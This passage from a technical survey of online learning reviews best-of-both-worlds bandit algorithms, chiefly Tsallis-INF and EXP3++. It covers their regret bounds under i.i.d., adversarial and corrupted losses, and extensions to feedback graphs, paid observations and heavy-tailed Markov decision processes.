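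Auer and Chiang refined the approach in 2016 and reached the optimal order on i.i.d. losses. They also proved that no algorithm with optimal pseudo-regret on i.i.d. losses can have an optimal high-probability bound on arbitrary losses. Later results, including those based on the self-bounding condition, therefore bound pseudo-regret.

### Adapting an adversarial algorithm

In 2014, Seldin and Slivkins took the opposite route and started from Exp3, whose guarantee leaves some freedom in how the learner explores. Their algorithm, EXP3++, keeps the weights of Exp3 and gives each option a small extra probability, which is larger when a running estimate of that option's gap is small. It has no switch and does not need to know T.

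The original EXP3++ algorithm had regret of order (log T)³ Σ_i 1/Δ_i on i.i.d. losses, plus a constant of order Δe^(1/Δ²), which is about 10^42 for Δ = 0.1. Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, removed the exponential constant and one factor of log T. They estimated the gaps from plain averages of the observed losses and reduced the extra exploration probability to order log t/(Δ̂²t), where Δ̂ is the estimated gap.

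Seldin and Slivkins had also defined the two regimes between random and arbitrary losses that Zimmert and Seldin could not cover. The original EXP3++ had logarithmic regret in both regimes, but the improved version has only its worst-case guarantee there.

Gaps are hard to estimate because the estimates are noisy. If the learner tries an option at the ideal rate of 1/(Δ²t), the variance of the option's estimated total loss is about Σ_{s≤t} Δ²s, or Δ²t²/2. The standard deviation is then about 0.7Δt, almost as large as the difference in total loss, Δt, that the learner is estimating.

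Wei and Luo avoided this difficulty in 2018. They bounded the regret in terms of the weight on options other than the best one, then used the gap to bound that weight by the regret. This argument needs only fixed gaps, so the mean losses may change from round to round. Their algorithm's regret grows like log T, but it can exceed the optimal order by a factor of N. In the same year, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced a setting in which an adversary can corrupt i.i.d. losses by a limited amount.

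Zimmert and Seldin published the Tsallis-INF algorithm in 2019. In the 2021 version of the paper, they defined the self-bounding regime, which includes fixed gaps and corrupted losses as special cases. The table compares the leading terms of the regret bounds.

| Algorithm | I.i.d. losses with gaps | Arbitrary losses |
|---|---|---|
| SAO, 2012 | (N/Δ) (log T)² log N | √(NT) (log T)^(3/2) log N |
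| EXP3++, 2014 | (log T)³ Σ 1/Δ_i | √(NT log N) |
| Auer and Chiang, 2016 | log T Σ 1/Δ_i | √(NT log T) |
| EXP3++, 2017 | (log T)² Σ 1/Δ_i | √(NT log N) |
| Wei and Luo, 2018 | up to N times the optimal order | √(NT log T) |
| Tsallis-INF, 2019 | log T Σ 1/Δ_i | √(NT) |

### Tsallis-INF

Tsallis-INF chooses the weights p that minimise the estimated past loss of the mixture minus (4/η_t) Σ_i √p(i). Hedge has the same form, but with Shannon entropy in place of the sum of square roots. Up to scaling and constants, that sum is the Tsallis entropy with power ½, which Audibert and Bubeck had used in the algorithm that removed log N from the regret bound.

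With the learning rate η_t = 2/√t, the weights are

p_t(i) = t / (L̂(i) − x)²,

where L̂(i) is the estimated total loss of option i and the learner chooses x so that the weights add up to 1. The weight on a worse option therefore falls with the square of its deficit, instead of exponentially. If the deficit is about Δ_i t, the weight is about 1/(Δ_i² t), which is the rate at which the learner should keep trying that option. Summing it over all rounds gives log T/Δ_i² trials, and each one costs Δ_i.

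In round 10,000 of the running example, each runner-up would have a weight of just under 1%. With full feedback, Hedge gives each runner-up about 10^(−13) of the best expert's weight. A learner that used Hedge's weights but saw only the losses of the experts it chose would almost certainly never observe a runner-up's loss again.

Zimmert and Seldin explain why the power has to be ½. For a general power α, a worse option keeps the right weight only if its learning rate is proportional to t^(−α) Δ_i^(1−2α). The gaps Δ_i are unknown, and they drop out of the formula only at α = ½. The power α = 1 corresponds to Exp3 and α = 0 to the algorithm of Wei and Luo.

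### How the proof produces log T

As with Hedge, the regret has two parts, one from overreacting to noise and one from lowering the learning rate. In Tsallis-INF, each option contributes at most about (η_t/2) p_t(i)^(3/2) times its squared loss estimate to the first part in each round. The estimate is non-zero with probability p_t(i) and is then at most 1/p_t(i), so its square has expected value at most 1/p_t(i). The expected contribution is therefore at most (η_t/2)√p_t(i), which equals √(p_t(i)/t). The second part has the same form.

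Zimmert and Seldin then remove the best option from both sums. The square root of its weight would stay close to 1, so they use a sharper inequality to replace it in the first sum with √p_t(i*) (1 − p_t(i*)), which is at most the total weight on the other options.

Masoudian and Seldin state the resulting bound in a general form that applies to other algorithms too. Writing q_t(i) for the expected value of p_t(i),

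R̄_T ≤ b Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} √(q_t(i)/t) + D,

with b = 5/4 for Tsallis-INF and a remainder D of order N log T. Two bounds follow from it:

- **Arbitrary losses.** The weights add up to at most 1, so the square roots in each round add up to at most √(N − 1). Since Σ_t 1/√t ≤ 2√T, the regret is at most 2b√((N − 1)T) + D.
- **Self-bounding environments.** The identity R̄_T = 2R̄_T − R̄_T and the condition with separate gaps give

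R̄_T ≤ Σ_t Σ_{i≠i*} (2b√(q_t(i)/t) − Δ_i q_t(i)) + C + 2D.

The term in brackets is at most b²/(Δ_i t) for any q_t(i). Summing over the rounds gives at most b²(log T + 1)/Δ_i for each option. The bracket reaches its maximum at q_t(i) = b²/(Δ_i² t), so in the proof's worst case the learner tries each option at the ideal rate, up to a constant.

This proof never shows that the learner has identified the best option, so it does not matter that the estimates are too noisy to reveal the gaps.

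For Hedge with full feedback, the corresponding bracket has p_t(i) in place of √p_t(i) and turns negative once t is large enough, so the regret stops growing. Under bandit feedback, the square root has infinite slope at zero, so some small weight always makes the bracket positive, and every round adds about 1/(Δ_i t).

The same analysis applied to Exp3 gives every option i a noise term of η_t p_t(i) · 1/p_t(i) = η_t, however rarely the learner chooses it. These terms add up to order √T even when there is a gap, which is why EXP3++ needed a separate mechanism for random losses.

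In the running example, Zimmert and Seldin's gap-dependent bound for this version of Tsallis-INF, with explicit constants, is about 3,780 at T = 1,000,000. The worst-case bound is about 12,650, and the gap-dependent bound is smaller after about 62,000 rounds. A second version subtracts ½ from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then adds ½ back. This lowers the variance and reduces the leading term to log T Σ_i 1/Δ_i, which is within a factor of 2 of the Lai–Robbins lower bound for small gaps.

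In simulations of up to 10 million rounds with i.i.d. losses, the second version came close to Thompson sampling, a leading algorithm for random losses, and clearly beat UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++. The algorithm of Wei and Luo did far worse because of its large constants. Zimmert and Seldin then kept the gaps fixed while switching the mean losses between a high and a low level in increasingly long phases. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, while the shifts barely affected the other algorithms.

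Fixed gaps with changing means also arise when the learner compares options in pairs and sees only which one wins. In 2014 Ailon and colleagues proposed running two bandit algorithms against each other, each choosing one side of the pair. One algorithm's choice shifts the other's chance of winning by the same amount for every option, so the gaps stay the same. Ailon and colleagues could not analyse this method for random preferences because no algorithm was then known to have logarithmic regret under such shifts. With two copies of Tsallis-INF and a unique best option, the regret is of order log T Σ_i 1/Δ_i.

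### Corruption, ties and a later start for the logarithm

The first bound of Lykouris and colleagues for corrupted bandits was of order

log T · Σ_i (NC + log T)/Δ_i,

which multiplies the corruption level C by N, by log T and by the inverse gaps. Gupta and colleagues replaced this product with a separate term NC. Tsallis-INF has regret of order

log T Σ_i 1/Δ_i + √(C log T Σ_i 1/Δ_i).

In the running example with C = 50 and T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, the bound of Lykouris and colleagues is about 390,000 and the Tsallis-INF bound is about 950. The Tsallis-INF bound applies to regret on the corrupted losses, but switching to the original losses adds at most 2C, which has no factor of N.

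Masoudian and Seldin found some slack in this result. Zimmert and Seldin maximise the bracket for each option separately, and in early rounds the maximising weights can add up to more than 1. Masoudian and Seldin require the weights in each round to add up to at most 1, which replaces log T in the leading term with

log( (N − 1)T / (Σ_i 1/Δ_i)² ).

If all the gaps equal Δ, this is log(Δ²T/(N − 1)), so the logarithm starts to grow only after about N/Δ² rounds. In the running example, the change lowers the leading term by 320 at any large T, for example from 760 to 440 at one million rounds.

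The same refinement matters more when C is large, because it replaces the factor log T in the corruption term with log( (N − 1)T / (C Σ_i 1/Δ_i) ), which shrinks as C grows. With C = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the corruption term falls from about 870 to about 530. The refined bound applies until C reaches (N − 1)T/Σ_i 1/Δ_i. When all the gaps equal Δ, this threshold is ΔT, the same as with expert advice.

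Both papers assume a unique best option. In 2021, Ito proved that Tsallis-INF keeps logarithmic regret on i.i.d. losses even when several options tie for best.

### When information has its own price

In some problems, choosing an option does not reveal its loss. A feedback graph describes such problems by listing which losses each choice reveals. With expert advice, any choice reveals all the losses, while in a bandit problem it reveals only the loss of the chosen option.

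*Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* covers graphs in which the learner can observe the losses of some options only by choosing certain others. In its main simulation, eight options form a ring. Choosing an option reveals the losses of its two neighbours, and only three of the eight also reveal their own.

Checking an option with gap Δ still takes about log T/Δ² observations, but each one can now add a constant amount to the regret instead of Δ, because the option that reveals the loss may be a bad one. The regret is therefore about log T/Δ². Without a known gap, the worst case is a Δ for which log T/Δ² is about ΔT. This happens near Δ = T^(−1/3) and gives regret of about T^(2/3) instead of √T, up to logarithmic factors.

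Under the self-bounding condition, the paper's algorithm has regret of order

δ (log N)² log T/Δ² + N (log N)² log T/Δ + C,

where δ measures how many options the learner needs to choose to observe the ones that do not reveal their own losses. It equals 3 for the ring. In the worst case, the regret is of order δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) log N. The algorithm adds random noise to the estimated losses and picks the smallest, so each round takes only about N log N operations. With the constants from the theory, it performed about as well as earlier algorithms on the ring. Two variants with smaller constants beat them all, although the proof may not cover one of these variants.

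*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies a problem in which the learner sees a context each round, such as a description of a user, and recommends one of N items. The learner can then choose which items' losses to observe, and each observation adds c to its regret. An item's expected loss is a linear function of d features of the context.

The condition here says that regret is at least Δ times the expected number of rounds in which the learner picks the wrong item for the context, minus C. When the learner is rarely wrong, it also needs to buy little feedback, so the purchases become part of the same self-bounding argument. Baudry and colleagues use this in two algorithms, both with worst-case regret of order (cNd)^(1/3) T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors:

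- The first has regret of order log T/Δ² on random losses, but the bound can be proportional to 1/μ², where μ is the probability of the rarest context. If that context appears in 1% of rounds, this factor is 10,000.
- The second avoids this factor. Its regret is of order cNd (log T)³/Δ² + N(d + cB)(log T)²/Δ + C, up to a term that does not depend on T, where B depends on how the contexts are distributed. Its leading term has two extra factors of log T, which multiply it by about 190 at T = 1,000,000.

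### Decisions with consequences

In a Markov decision process, each choice also affects the state the learner faces next. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* studies T episodes of H steps each, with losses that have no upper limit. It assumes that the average of |ℓ|^(1+ε) is at most σ^(1+ε), for some ε between 0 and 1. The condition compares the learner with a fixed policy, and Δ(s, a) is the gap for action a in state s.

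The algorithm uses Tsallis entropy with power 1/(1+ε), which is ½ when the variance is finite, and ignores any loss above a threshold that rises over time. If the learner knows how its actions affect the next situation, the leading term of the regret is of order

W = σ^((1+ε)/ε) log T · Σ Δ(s, a)^(−1/ε),

summed over all pairs in which a is not the best action, and multiplied by a polynomial in the number of steps, situations and actions. For ε = 1, this has the familiar form log T/Δ. For ε = ½ the gaps enter as 1/Δ², because extreme losses make a small difference harder to detect. Corruption adds a term of order C^(1/(1+ε)) W^(ε/(1+ε)), and the worst-case regret is of order σT^(1/(1+ε)).

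Removing the best option from the upper bound is harder here than in a bandit problem because the best policy spreads its probability over many situations, leaving no single option to take out of the sum. The proof instead shows that only earlier wrong actions can make the learner visit a situation more often than the best policy would. The total excess is at most H times the probability the learner places on wrong actions, and the condition limits that probability.

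If the learner also has to estimate how its actions affect the next situation, the bound grows like (log T)². The algorithm restarts whenever the number of visits to some situation-action pair has doubled, which happens on the order of log T times for each pair.
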